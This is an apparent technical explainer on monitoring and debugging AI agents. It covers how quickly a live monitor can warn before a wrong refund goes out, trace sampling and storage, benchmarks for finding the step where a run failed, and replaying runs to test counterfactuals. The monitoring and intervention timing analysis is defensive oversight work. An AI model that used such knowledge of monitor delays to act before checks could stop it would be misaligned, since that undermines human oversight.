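Capture is the time the instrumentation takes to write the record. Export is the wait until the record reaches the monitor, and queue is the wait until the monitor is free to read it. Judgement is the time the monitor takes to reach a verdict. Notification is the time until a person or program receives the warning, and intervention is the time until the agent has stopped.

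In the refund run, the bad step ends at 9 seconds and the payment goes out at 21, so D must be under 12 seconds. Suppose the monitor is a language model that takes 8 seconds to judge a step, and that capture and queueing take no time. With OpenTelemetry's default batches, the record may not arrive until 14 seconds, and the warning would then come at 22 seconds, one second after the refund. With a stream that adds half a second, the warning would come at 17.5 seconds.

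| How the record travels | Longest export delay | Warning at | Before the refund at 21 s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spans in default batches | 5 s | 22 s | No |
| Log records, default delay | 1 s | 18 s | Yes |
| Event stream (assumed delay) | 0.5 s | 17.5 s | Yes |
| Inspect's shared copy, default interval | 10 s | 27 s | No |

The 5-second delay is a worst case, and whether it occurs depends on when the library starts counting, which the OpenTelemetry specification leaves open. The first span of the refund run closes at 1.6 seconds. If the library counts 5-second intervals from then on, it exports at 6.6 and 11.6 seconds, and the warning comes at 19.6, in time. If it instead starts a new count when the next span enters an empty queue, at 8.8 seconds, it exports at 13.8 and the warning comes at 21.8, too late. A company that relies on a margin this small should shorten the delay and then measure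 it.

Queueing can delay verdicts more than batching does. If a single monitor reviewed every span in order and spent 8 seconds on each, the policy read, the sixth span to close, would get its verdict about 50 seconds into the run. The shop would need several monitors working in parallel, or a fast rule that picks out the few steps worth a slow review.

Few published figures cover the total delay. Zheng and colleagues did not report how long the second model in AgentSight, the operating-system tracer, takes to reach a verdict. That model runs asynchronously, so the agent carries on without waiting for it. This keeps the overhead low, but the agent may have sent the password file before the verdict arrives.

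With the stream, the shop has 3.5 seconds left to notify someone and intervene. Hardly anyone could read a message and react that quickly, so a program would have to stop the agent. Inspect's strongest pause would come too late, because it holds a run at its next model call. When the warning comes at 17.5 seconds, the refund agent is in the middle of a model call that will end with a request to pay. The harness would make the payment at 21 seconds, and the pause would take effect at 21.4. The program would instead have to cancel the run or refuse the payment.

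Cancelling is not always immediate either. UK AISI warns that cancelling a single tool call in Inspect may never stop some kinds of running code. The remaining options are to cancel the whole run and, if that fails too, to kill the process.

### Keeping only some of the runs

Operators with a lot of traffic often keep only a sample of their traces. OpenTelemetry lets them choose which traces to keep as early as just before a trace begins or as late as when its spans are in the Collector, a separate program that receives spans and forwards them to storage.

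In head sampling, the software decides at the start of a run whether to keep it, with some probability s of keeping it. It passes the decision along with the trace identifier, so that other programs keep or drop their parts of the same run. The software does almost no work for a dropped run. OpenTelemetry keeps every run by default, so a company loses runs this way only if someone has changed the setting.

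The weakness of head sampling is that the software chooses before anything has gone wrong. If k runs are bad and the software decides on each one independently, it drops all of them with probability (1 − s)^k. The chance of keeping at least one is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − s)^k

With s = 2% and k = 10, P is about 18%, so the shop could send ten wrong refunds and would probably have no trace of any of them. At 2%, it would take 149 bad runs for the chance of keeping at least one to reach 95%. To get the same chance with only ten bad runs, the shop would have to keep about 26% of all runs. At the rate of one in 1,024 that Google's Dapper first used in production, the chance of catching one of ten is about 1%. Even when a bad run is kept, someone still has to notice what is wrong with it.

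Tail sampling suits rare failures better. The Collector holds all the spans of a run until the run ends, then keeps the run if it contains an error, took unusually long or matches some other rule. It can also keep a small random share of the remaining runs.

This takes time and memory, and both grow with the length of the run. A hypothetical service that starts 100 runs a minute, each lasting 30 minutes and producing 5 megabytes of spans, would have about 3,000 runs open at any moment, and the Collector would have to hold up to 15 gigabytes. If each run were a web request that took one second, fewer than two would be open at a time. The rule must also detect the failure. In the refund run no call fails and nothing is slow, so a rule based on errors would drop the trace. A rule that compares policy versions would keep it, but only after the money had been sent.

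A live monitor should read the stream before any sampling. A monitor placed after a 2% head sampler never receives the other 98% of runs. OpenTelemetry lets a program record a span without marking it for export, and span processors inside the program still receive it. A shop could therefore check every refund as it happens and store only a few of the traces.

Moshkovich and Zeltyn (2025), in *Taming Uncertainty via Automation*, recommend combining random sampling with "anomaly-triggered escalation", which means recording more once something looks odd, and with "smart retention" of what is already stored. They don't test the combination. Escalation starts too late to capture early errors like the one at step 3. If the harness starts recording message content only when the payment looks strange, the trace won't include the text of the old policy.

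### How large the traces get

Agent traces that include message content are large mainly because they repeat themselves. Since each request contains the whole conversation so far, a recorder that stores every request in full stores the first message again at every step. If each step adds m bytes and the run has N steps, the requests add up to

m + 2m + … + Nm = m × N(N + 1)/2

If each step adds 2 kilobytes, a 1,000-step run contains 2 megabytes of distinct text but about 1 gigabyte of recorded requests, because each request repeats the earlier steps. The recorded requests grow more slowly once the harness starts to drop older material.

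UK AISI's *Log Files* reports this quadratic growth in practice. Inspect's logs can reach several gigabytes, although one log covers a whole evaluation and may hold many runs. Inspect's developers changed the format to store each repeated message once and to compress the result better. Logs of typical agent tests, such as SWE-Bench (repairing software) and Cybench (computer security), became about ten times smaller, and logs of longer tasks shrank even more. tidyverse, a project that makes tools for the programming language R, removed repeated content from its own evaluation logs, which made the logs of long runs with many tool calls roughly four times smaller.

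Uploads had a similar problem until late October 2026, because Inspect uploaded the entire log file again each time it saved new results to Amazon's S3 storage service. It now uploads only what is new. Another change that month fixed diagnostic logs that grew to many gigabytes when Inspect reused stored model replies.

Recording at the operating-system level produces many small events and less repeated text. When Zheng and colleagues monitored six coding agents working together on one project, AgentSight produced 3,153 events, even after merging related ones. That is far more than the few dozen a person could read while the agents worked.

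Operators can also thin out old records. METR's Hawk samples each job's processor and memory use about once a minute, and when a run passes 500 samples, it keeps fewer of the older ones. A chart of a week-long run shows roughly one point per hour, except for the last few hours, which stay in full detail. About 30 days after the run ends, Hawk deletes the individual readings and keeps only the averages and peaks. An average is still informative for processor use, but a transcript can't be averaged, and thinning it may remove the one line that explains a wrong refund.

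## Finding the step where a run went wrong

A week after the wrong refund, the shop's employee knows the amount was wrong and has a trace of twelve spans, which takes a few minutes to search. Many runs are much longer. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) notes that runs in which agents fix software problems often exceed 40 steps, and that a long task can produce over 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

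### Reading a run on a timeline

Most trace viewers show a run as a tree next to a timeline. Each span has its own row, indented under the operation that started it, and a bar shows when the operation began and how long it took. Clicking a row opens the span's attributes and, if the developers chose to record it, its text. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers rarely read a raw log from top to bottom. They use viewers such as Arize Phoenix to filter spans by attribute and open only the branches they need. Some agents support this better than others. According to AAIF's *agent observability what to track first*, OpenClaw has an official plugin that exports spans for model calls and tool use, while Hermes mainly keeps transcripts and relies on an optional plugin for tracing.

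In the refund run, the agent went wrong when it read an old policy document. That step took only 0.2 seconds, so it is easy to miss on the timeline, where the longest bar is the twelve-second model call before the payment. Bar lengths help find a slow server or an agent that keeps repeating a search, but they don't help find an outdated document, which opens as quickly as a current one.

The employee would do better to start at the payment and work backwards. The tree shows which operation started which, but in this run every span sits directly under the root, so nothing in the tree connects the amount to the policy. The employee has to open the model call that requested the payment and read the text the model received. Each request repeats the whole conversation, so the quickest way to find what's new is to compare this call's input with the previous call's. The only additions are the request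 to read the policy and the policy itself, with its old date at the top. If the trace doesn't include content, the employee can't follow the error back any further than the payment.

Some debuggers also let people intervene. The five developers interviewed for *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) had trouble finding errors in long conversations between agents, and their tools gave them little way to experiment. The researchers then built AGDebugger, which shows an overview of the message history and lets a developer go back to an earlier message, edit it and resume the run from there. In a study with 14 participants, resetting the conversation this way proved important for debugging. With so few people, the study is better evidence of how developers work than of how much time the tool saves.

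### Why the alarming step is usually not the faulty one

The refund run went wrong at step 3, where the agent made the mistake that led to the alarming payment at step 5.

Later steps often look worse than the step that caused the trouble, because each one builds on the text before it. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang et al., 2026) calls this "downstream contamination". In one run it describes, an agent clicks on the wrong thing at step 12, lands on an irrelevant web page, and spends the following steps on failed attempts to recover. Someone who judged each step separately would probably mistake one of those attempts for the original error.

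Researchers therefore look for the *first decisive error*. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, define it with a thought experiment. Keep everything before step t as it was, replace the agent's action at step t with a correct one, and let the run continue from there. If the run now succeeds, step t was a decisive error. The first decisive error is

t* = min { t : correcting the action at step t makes the run succeed }

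In the refund run, a correction at step 5 would also have worked, since the agent could have checked the policy's date before paying. Under the definition, the run went wrong at step 3, because that is the earliest step where a correction would have worked.

Annotators can still disagree about which step went wrong. Read literally, the formula could even pick step 2, because an agent that had fetched the current policy then would have paid the right amount. Nobody would call looking up the order a mistake, so annotators also have to judge which actions were wrong. They may also disagree about who was responsible. Jin and colleagues count only the model's actions as candidates, not what a tool returns. If the old policy was the only copy the agent could find, one annotator might blame the agent for ignoring the date and another might blame the shop for leaving the file there. A corrected run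 may also succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Annotators rarely run the experiment, so they mostly have to imagine how it would end.

For such reasons, a benchmark that Bakish and colleagues cite from 2026 accepts several defensible answers per failure. People agree more easily on broader questions. In a study of software tasks, *Verifying the Verifiers* asked annotators to attribute failures using a fixed set of categories, and they reached a kappa of 0.929. (Kappa is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict.)

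### What the benchmarks ask for

Four projects from 2025 and 2026 come up repeatedly in this research. They measure different things, so their scores aren't comparable.

| Project | Size | Who labelled it | Task | First reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 failed runs | Human experts | Name the responsible agent and the decisive step | 53.5% for the agent, 14.2% for the step |
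| TRAIL | 148 traces | Four annotators | Find every error, with its span and type | 11% |
| MAST | 1,642 traces | People and models | Say which kinds of failure occurred | No score for finding steps |
| AgentTelemetry | 2,940 configurations | Automatic, from planted faults | Detect the planted fault | 8 of 8 fault types |

**Who&When** is the standard test for finding the step where a run went wrong. It has 126 runs by automatically generated teams of agents and 58 by hand-built teams. In the first experiments, a model read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time, or narrowed it down by repeatedly choosing which half contained the error. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which cites the results in the table, adds that some methods did worse than random guessing.

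The traces in *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) are closer to what a company would have in storage, because they come from OpenTelemetry-based software. They record agents answering research questions or repairing software. Annotators with experience in software engineering and log debugging found 841 errors, spread over 575 of the 1,987 spans. Under joint accuracy, the main score, a predicted error counts only if both its span and its category match the human label (*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, 2026). The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3% on the research questions and 5.0% on the software tasks.

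The score is low partly because models are expected to find every error, including minor ones. About 42% of the errors are badly formatted output or ignored instructions, and many of those did little harm. A model could find the one error that ruined a run and still score poorly because it missed several trivial ones, even though finding that one error would be enough for someone investigating a wrong refund.

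**MAST** is a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure in multi-agent systems, in three groups: poor system design, poor coordination between agents, and weak checking of the work. It is based on 150 traces, on which expert annotators agreed well (kappa 0.88), and a model then labeled many more. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents that handle computer outages and similar IT work. A MAST label describes a whole run and doesn't identify the step that went wrong. The refund run would probably get a label for weak checking, which is correct but could describe step 3, 4 or 5.

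**AgentTelemetry** tests whether the trace holds enough information to diagnose a fault. According to *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), its main argument is that traces should record each agent's identity, handoffs of work between agents, safety checks, timing and status. AgentTelemetry's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, reports that the toolkit detected all eight types of planted fault, including agents that delegate in a circle, endless retries and runaway spending. Faults like these change the shape of a trace, so a program can find them by counting. The toolkit also checks whether model output is based on the documents the agent retrieved, by measuring how many words they share. The refund would pass that check because the amount follows from the document the agent retrieved, even though it was the wrong document.

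### The best results of 2026

Models alone have improved a great deal on Who&When. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models the 126 runs from generated teams, with each step cut to 1,500 characters. GPT-5.5 did best of the eleven, finding the decisive step in 45.2% of the runs. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, tested separately, scored between 45.2% and 50.0%. A random guess is right about 12% of the time.

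Bakish and colleagues did better by changing how the model reads the log. One model turns the log into a graph, in which each node is a stretch of work and an edge means that a later stretch reused something from an earlier one. A second model starts at a suspicious node and follows the edges backwards. It can move the blame to an earlier node only if it confirms the link in the original log. In the refund run, an edge from the policy read to the payment would show the connection that the span tree lacks.

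The researchers also tested simpler changes. Grouping consecutive steps by the same agent, without adding any information, raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 20.6% to 48.4%. Opus 5, a much newer model, gained only 2.4 points. Many of the low scores of 2025 seem to have come from the format of the log rather than an inability to diagnose failures. A company that uses an older or cheaper model to read its traces should probably give it structured spans instead of one long transcript.

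Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues don't ask a model for an opinion at all. Their method, SOAP, runs the log through a small open model and examines the numbers inside it. Each step i gets a score S(i) for how unusual it looks compared with steps from other failed runs. SOAP then passes suspicion backwards:

S̃(i) = S(i) + γ × B(i)

B(i) is the average score of the later steps, weighted by the model's attention to step i when it reads each of them. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much B(i) counts. Suppose the policy read scores 0.4, the payment 0.6 and the email 0.1. The payment draws on the policy read, and the email draws only on the payment. With γ = 1, the policy read gets 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 and the payment gets 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, so SOAP picks the right step. But looking up the order would get the same bonus of 0.6, because the payment draws on that too. SOAP therefore picks the policy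 read only if it already looks a little odd, and an old policy may look entirely normal.

Jin and colleagues also use a model's internal numbers, but they train a small second network on labelled failures to recognise decisive steps. In the table below, "plain prompt" means giving Opus 5 the whole log at once, and RAFFLES is a 2025 method that prompts a model in several stages.

| Method | Year | Generated teams | Hand-built teams |
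|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 51.6% | 22.4% |
| Plain prompt, Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | 46.4% | 22.4% |
| Adaptive Influence Graphs, Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | 55.2% | 29.3% |
| SOAP, Qwen3.5-9B | 2026 | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| ReCast, Qwen3.5-27B | 2026 | 45.4% | 33.3% |

The original 14.2% for finding the step is clearly out of date, and so is the statement in *AgenTracer* that reasoning models generally score below 10%. The graph method beats the 51.6% from RAFFLES by only 3.6 points, which is four or five of the 125 runs and could be luck. The differences in the last column are even less certain, because SOAP's test used half of the 58 runs, so one run changes the score by more than three points. TRAIL's 11% describes models from the spring of 2025 and is a poor guide to current models.

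Higher scores have come from easier conditions. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then planting an error, so the faulty step is known. On its text runs, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 63.6% when it judged one step at a time. ReCast scored 91.4% after training on other runs from the same benchmark. Trained on different data, it scored 45.4% and 33.3% on Who&When's naturally occurring failures. Some of the gap may come from ReCast learning what planted errors look like. Zhao and colleagues found a similar shortcut in their own data. In one set of agent configurations, a rule based only on the order of the tools identified every unnecessary permission. The Who&When scores are the safer guide for a company whose agents' errors occur naturally.

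### Whether a model can replace the person reading

A model that finds the decisive step half the time could still be useful, for instance if its other guesses were close. The graph method comes within three steps of the answer in 84% of the runs by generated teams, but that is easier to do in a short run. If a random guess succeeds about 12% of the time, a typical run has only about eight steps, and allowing an error of three steps in either direction covers up to seven of them.

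Errors are harder to locate in longer runs. No method in the table reaches 35% on the hand-built teams' runs, where Jin and colleagues found that a random guess succeeds about 6% of the time. When the decisive error came at step 5 or later, Sonnet 4 found it in 10.8% of cases from the raw log and 40.5% with the graph. In TRAIL, accuracy in locating errors fell as traces grew (a correlation of −0.38). The software traces averaged about 617,000 tokens, and three of the eight models could not fit them in their context windows. Models with larger windows can take in such traces but may still miss the important line.

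Cost is a smaller problem. Deshpande and colleagues paid annotators $12.66 per trace for 30 to 40 minutes of work. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, a model could read an average TRAIL trace from the research tasks, about 287,000 tokens, for 57 cents. Judging one step at a time would cost about $4 for a trace of that length with 13 equal steps, because the model rereads the earlier steps each time. The graph method adds the cost of building and checking the graph. These costs are affordable for a failure that someone already wants to understand, but may not be for every run of a busy service.

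Whether the model saves a person time depends on how easily they can recognise a wrong answer. Suppose reading a trace takes 35 minutes, checking the model's answer takes 5, and the model is right half the time. The person then spends 5 minutes on every trace and another 35 on half of them, an average of 22.5 minutes. This saves about a third of the time, but only if the 5-minute check reliably catches wrong answers.

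An explanation of a failed run can be wrong even if every statement in it is true. A model that blames step 5 of the refund run might correctly report that the agent paid without asking anyone to approve the amount. If the shop then added an approval step, the approver would check the next refund against the same old policy and let it through. The only firm test of an explanation is to change the suspected step and run the agent again.

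Models can also be wrong in a consistent direction. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested a system that investigates failed software runs. The strongest version of the system executes code and runs tests. With GPT-5.2 Codex, the system reached a kappa of 0.833, close to the human figure. Weaker models tended to blame a defect in the task when the agent was at fault. Errors in the same direction don't cancel out, so a total drawn from hundreds of such verdicts would be misleading. It is also unclear whether more information helps. When Bakish and colleagues gave the model the correct final answer to the task, its step accuracy fell from 55.2% to 52.0%, a change small enough to be noise.

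An explanation is easier to check if it comes with evidence. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes AgentRx, which derives rules from the tool descriptions and the company's policies. It tests each step against these rules and records every violation with its evidence, then has a model choose the critical step. Microsoft built a benchmark of 115 hand-annotated failed runs to evaluate it. For the refund agent, a rule that compares policy versions would flag step 3, and an employee could confirm the problem in seconds, but AgentRx would have to derive that rule itself.

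*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises companies to keep people involved in attributing failures. That seems right for any failure that matters, since the best scores are around half. A model's answer is most useful as a suggestion of where to look first.

All of these methods also begin with a run that someone already knows has failed, which a live monitor doesn't know. Zhao and colleagues tested whether methods based on a run's size and structure could tell failed runs from successful ones on tau-bench, a set of customer-service tasks much like the refund. Even with the complete trace, when given one failed and one successful run, the best method ranked the failed one as more suspicious about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

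## Replaying a run, unchanged or with one thing altered

An engineer can test whether the old policy caused the wrong refund by returning the agent to the moment it read the file, replacing the old policy with the current one and letting the agent continue. Engineers call this replay, though they also use the word for several other things. Anthropic has studied real incidents by resampling, and OpenAI has used replay to test a monitor.

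| Kind of replay | What runs again | What it can answer | What it can't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing the record | Nothing | What did the agent read, write and do? | Could the run have gone differently? |
| Stubbed replay | The harness, with recorded model and tool responses | Does the harness, or a change to it, handle these inputs correctly? | What would the model do with a different input? |
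| Live restart from a saved point | The model and tools, from step k onward | How often does the run go wrong from here? | What makes it go wrong? |
| Resampling after an edit | The model and tools, from step k onward, with one thing changed | Does the change affect how often the run goes wrong? | Is this the only cause, and would the change help on other tasks? |

*Good to Go* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses "replay" in another sense, to mean repeating an agent's recorded tool calls on a schedule without the model.

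A stubbed replay never calls the model, so it is fast, cheap and repeatable. But a replay that relies on recorded results stops being valid once the agent does something new. Suppose the shop wants to know whether a newer model would have handled the ticket better, and feeds it the recorded tool results. If the new model tries to look up the customer's earlier refunds and the original run never did, the recording contains no result to return.

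In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) restarted coding agents partway through their runs, with either the same model or a different one, and measured how soon they diverged from the recorded run. When the model changed 30% of the way through, 74–77% of the restarted runs took a different action at the first step, compared with 6–35% when the model stayed the same. Only 3–8% of the remaining recorded steps were still usable. Both models were small and solved almost none of the tasks, so the exact figures may not carry over to stronger agents. But scoring a new model against an old model's recorded tool results probably means testing it on situations it would never have reached.

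### Getting back to step k

To replay a run from step k, the software must restore the harness to its state at that step.

1. During the original run, record every input that the harness's own code does not determine. These are mainly model responses and tool results, but also clock readings and random numbers.
2. Start the harness again with the same task, settings and starting data.
3. Whenever the harness calls the model or a tool before step k, intercept the call, check that it matches the recorded one, and return the recorded response.
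4. At step k, make the edit, if there is one, and stop supplying recorded responses.
5. Let the model and the tools, or safe copies of the tools, run to the end.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial that also uses a refund agent as its example, describe one turn of an agent's loop as

S(r+1) = Update(S(r), Y(r), A(r), O(r))

where S is the agent's state, Y is the model's output, A is the action that the harness reads out of that output, and O is the result of the action. The harness can work out A from Y. If its code is deterministic, the starting state and the recorded values of Y and O are therefore enough to rebuild every later state.

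In the refund run, step k would be the model call that starts at 9 seconds. The replay returns three recorded model responses and three recorded tool results, including the old policy, then calls the model live from step k onward. Replaying the recorded steps uses almost no compute and doesn't touch the shop's database.

The alternative is to save the whole state at each step and load it again later. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) gives two examples. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves checkpoints that let a developer resume a run from an earlier step. Temporal, which manages long-running workflows, uses its recorded history to resume a workflow after a crash, and developers can also test changed workflow code against that history. Loading a checkpoint is quicker than repeating hundreds of steps, but it restores only what someone thought to save.

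SymTrace, a research system by Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, follows the first approach. In Snapshot mode, it copies each model request with its response and each tool call with its result. It also builds a graph of which events depended on which, and separately stores the order in which they happened, because the graph alone may allow several orders. The saved bundle is

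S = ⟨T, s₀, c, G, O, R⟩

which holds the task T, starting state s₀, settings c, dependency graph G, observed order O and recorded responses R.

In Replay mode, SymTrace restarts the agents and compares each call with the record by position and content. The agents receive the recorded response if the call matches; otherwise, the replay stops. At the chosen step, SymTrace applies the edit and reconnects the live model and tools.

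Replaying a run with an edit works only if the agents' own code is deterministic and someone has reset any outside data that matters. For example, if a shop has already refunded an order and the replay uses the real order database, the payment tool might refuse a second refund, and the engineer could mistake the refusal for an effect of the edit.

Luan and colleagues tested SymTrace on 536 failed runs by three multi-agent systems, mostly on web tasks. When SymTrace reused the recorded steps and restarted at the faulty one, the original failure recurred in 80.78% of attempts, compared with 67.97% when the agents began the task again. The reused steps always matched the record exactly, so the attempts that didn't reproduce the failure were due to what happened after the restart and to mistakes by the model that judged the results. In 71% of the cases, SymTrace had only two or three steps to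 reuse. It outperformed starting again by about 10 percentage points in those cases and by 26 points when it could reuse at least nine steps.

### Testing a code change against a recorded run

Chronicle, a tool by Chawla and Koul, lets a developer turn a past incident into a test that runs every time someone changes the code. The developer marks each *boundary*, a place where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses which way to go next. Each time the run crosses one, Chronicle saves an "envelope" with the input, the output and details such as the model version. It numbers the crossings, so the third crossing of a boundary named `agent` is `agent[3]`.

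In a full replay, every boundary returns its recorded output, and only the code between the boundaries runs. In a *cut-point replay*, the developer chooses some boundary crossings to run live with new code. Suppose the shop changes `send_refund` to recalculate each amount under the current policy and refuse any mismatch. The test returns the recorded responses up to the model's request for payment, then runs the new `send_refund` against a dummy payment service. The test passes if the tool refuses the recorded amount. It can't show whether the agent would then find the right policy, because that takes a live model.

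Chronicle raises an error if the agent crosses a stubbed boundary more or fewer times than in the recording. It doesn't detect when the same calls happen in a different order, which was the only fault in the agent that cancelled an appointment before finding a new one. SymTrace would stop at the first out-of-order call because it also checks position. Chronicle can also give misleading results when a boundary depends on something outside its recorded input, such as a clock or database. Any unmarked call runs live during replay.

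The developers tested Chronicle on six small incidents. In one, an agent sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, when the request was for about $1,000. In all six, the cut-point tests failed the original code and passed both the repaired code and harmless edits. Tests that stubbed every boundary failed the repaired code as well as the original, because they returned the recorded unsafe result whether or not the tool had a safeguard.

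Chawla and Koul then planted 192 small faults in the repaired tools. The cut-point tests caught 51 and the fully stubbed tests caught none. None of the faults that the cut-point tests missed would have let the recorded unsafe action through, but each recording covers only one input, so a fault that affects a different refund could go unnoticed. The developers also wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together and simulated the model calls. The results show that the mechanism works, but not how many real faults it would catch.

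### Why a live restart takes a different path

Once the model runs live again, it may not repeat what it did before. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, so identical input should give identical output, but on shared servers the output often differs.

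Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A model server processes requests from several customers together, in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and the low-level routines, called kernels, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two tokens scores higher when the scores are nearly equal. Every later token is then generated from different text, so an agent could call a different tool because other customers were using the server at the time.

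*GYROval* (2026) describes a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which a large open-weight model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs at temperature zero. With kernels that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation and describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for serving models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the processors change the output too, as well as batch size, especially in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

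Repeatable output makes a server slower. *GYROval* puts the loss at roughly 33% of throughput. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output can cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%, and suggests that this may be why people mostly use the method for debugging. The slowdown may shrink, since *CoRun* (2026) keeps output repeatable by controlling how requests are grouped, with 15–324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels. *Vosti* (2026) also found that the deterministic modes of both SGLang and vLLM, another serving program, produced mismatches when other conditions changed, such as how the server divided up a long prompt.

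These remedies are for people who run their own models. A company that rents a model usually can't control the batch, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that results may vary even at temperature zero. Some rented reasoning models reject or ignore the temperature setting, according to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026).

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) repeated requests to a rented model with the same seed (the starting value for the random choices), and none of four comparisons matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 matched. Four comparisons is a tiny sample, and the temperature was 1. People who run their own models can't assume repeatability either. At temperature zero, one of the two models Gonuguntla tested departed from its own recorded run in over 90% of restarts, and the other did so in about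 half.

Even if the model's output were fixed, the rest of the world could still change. The table applies some of the sources of variation that Hydari and Iqbal list, and a few others, to the refund run.

| What differs | Example in the refund run | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Outside data | The shop has replaced the policy, so a live read returns the new one | Return the recorded result or restore the old data |
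| The clock | The customer's refund deadline has passed since the original run | Supply the recorded time |
| Hidden state | A test payment service that fails at random fails on different calls | Save the position of the random number generator |
| Side effects | `send_refund` pays the customer again | Use a dummy payment service |

Changed data also caused problems in Luan and colleagues' tests. Wikipedia's server responded normally to one agent during the original run but rejected its requests during the replay because it had made too many.

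Hidden state is harder to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from a test environment in which tools fail at random, then continued from each one using a fixed script instead of a model. Every restored copy was identical to the saved state, byte for byte, but the copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20%. The saved state did not include the position of the random number generator. Once they saved that too, every copy matched the original run.

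Two common checks would have missed this problem. Five copies of the same state always matched, because they shared the same wrong position. The final result was always the same too, because the script retried each failed call until it worked. Only a step-by-step comparison with the original run revealed the difference.

### How closely replays have matched the original

Whether a replay matches the original run depends heavily on what the researchers compare. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed all 71 failed runs in an old collection from AppWorld, a test environment in which agents use simulated phone apps. They reran the agents' recorded code without calling a model, twice under each of two settings, for 284 replays in total. A run passed only if the printed output, database changes and test results all matched the original both times.

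| What had to match | Original settings | Random generator reset before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database and test results | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database and test results | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test results only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most of the gap in the first row came from login tokens, whose text depended on random numbers. Of the 30 runs that logged in more than once, only one passed with the original settings. Ignoring the printed text seems reasonable if the recorded code will run to the end. It is riskier if a live model takes over, because the model would read the changed text and might react to it.

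Even the strictest check missed a difference between two replays of the same run. Liu and Lu took a run that had passed under both settings and added a short program that logged out of the current session, then used the first login token to try to add a row to the app's playlist data. This worked in one replay and failed in the other, because the first token and the current session's token were the same only in the replay that failed. A replay can therefore match the record up to step k and still go wrong at step k + 1 for reasons unrelated to the agent.

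*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) measured how often complete live reruns agree, using 2,957 recorded runs from 12 combinations of model and task. The agents reviewed invented compliance alerts or errors in financial data. On the data errors, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs for 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order for only 26%. In one case, the agent decided in all three runs to quarantine the record of a trade with a negative price, but only in the first run did it also call the tool that alerts a person. Comparing only the decisions would have missed this difference.

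The 84% may also be too high. When the software couldn't find a valid decision in the agent's answer to a data-error case, it recorded "quarantine", and the logs don't show how often this happened. The number of reruns matters as well. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the chance that k runs all agree is

0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ

which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. Khatchadourian ran the rented models three times per case and the local ones eight times, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

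There is less data on replaying individual decisions. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) proposes that replay tools report an *action-match rate*, which is how often a replayed model takes the recorded action, but gives no figure for it. Shah observes that a local model with a fixed seed, serving one request at a time, replays exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp looked at several other systems that restart agents partway through a run and found that none reported a measured match with the original either.

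Gonuguntla measured how well the environment was restored. Of 11,702 repeated commands, 99.99% gave the same return code as before. That is reassuring, but a return code mainly shows whether a command succeeded, and a repeated command can succeed again with a different result.

### A counterfactual for the refund

Because a live model may act differently each time, one restart with the new policy proves very little. Suppose the shop restarts the refund agent 40 times at the model call that follows the policy read. In 20 restarts the agent gets the old policy, as in the original run. In the other 20 it gets the current one. A dummy payment service records the amount and pays nothing. The agent requests the right refund 3 times with the old policy and 18 times with the current one, so the estimated effect is

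18/20 − 3/20 = 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75

or 75 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 46 to 87 points, using Newcombe's method, which works well for small groups. The size of the effect is uncertain, but chance is a very unlikely explanation for all of it. To make the interval about half as wide, the shop would need roughly four times as many restarts.

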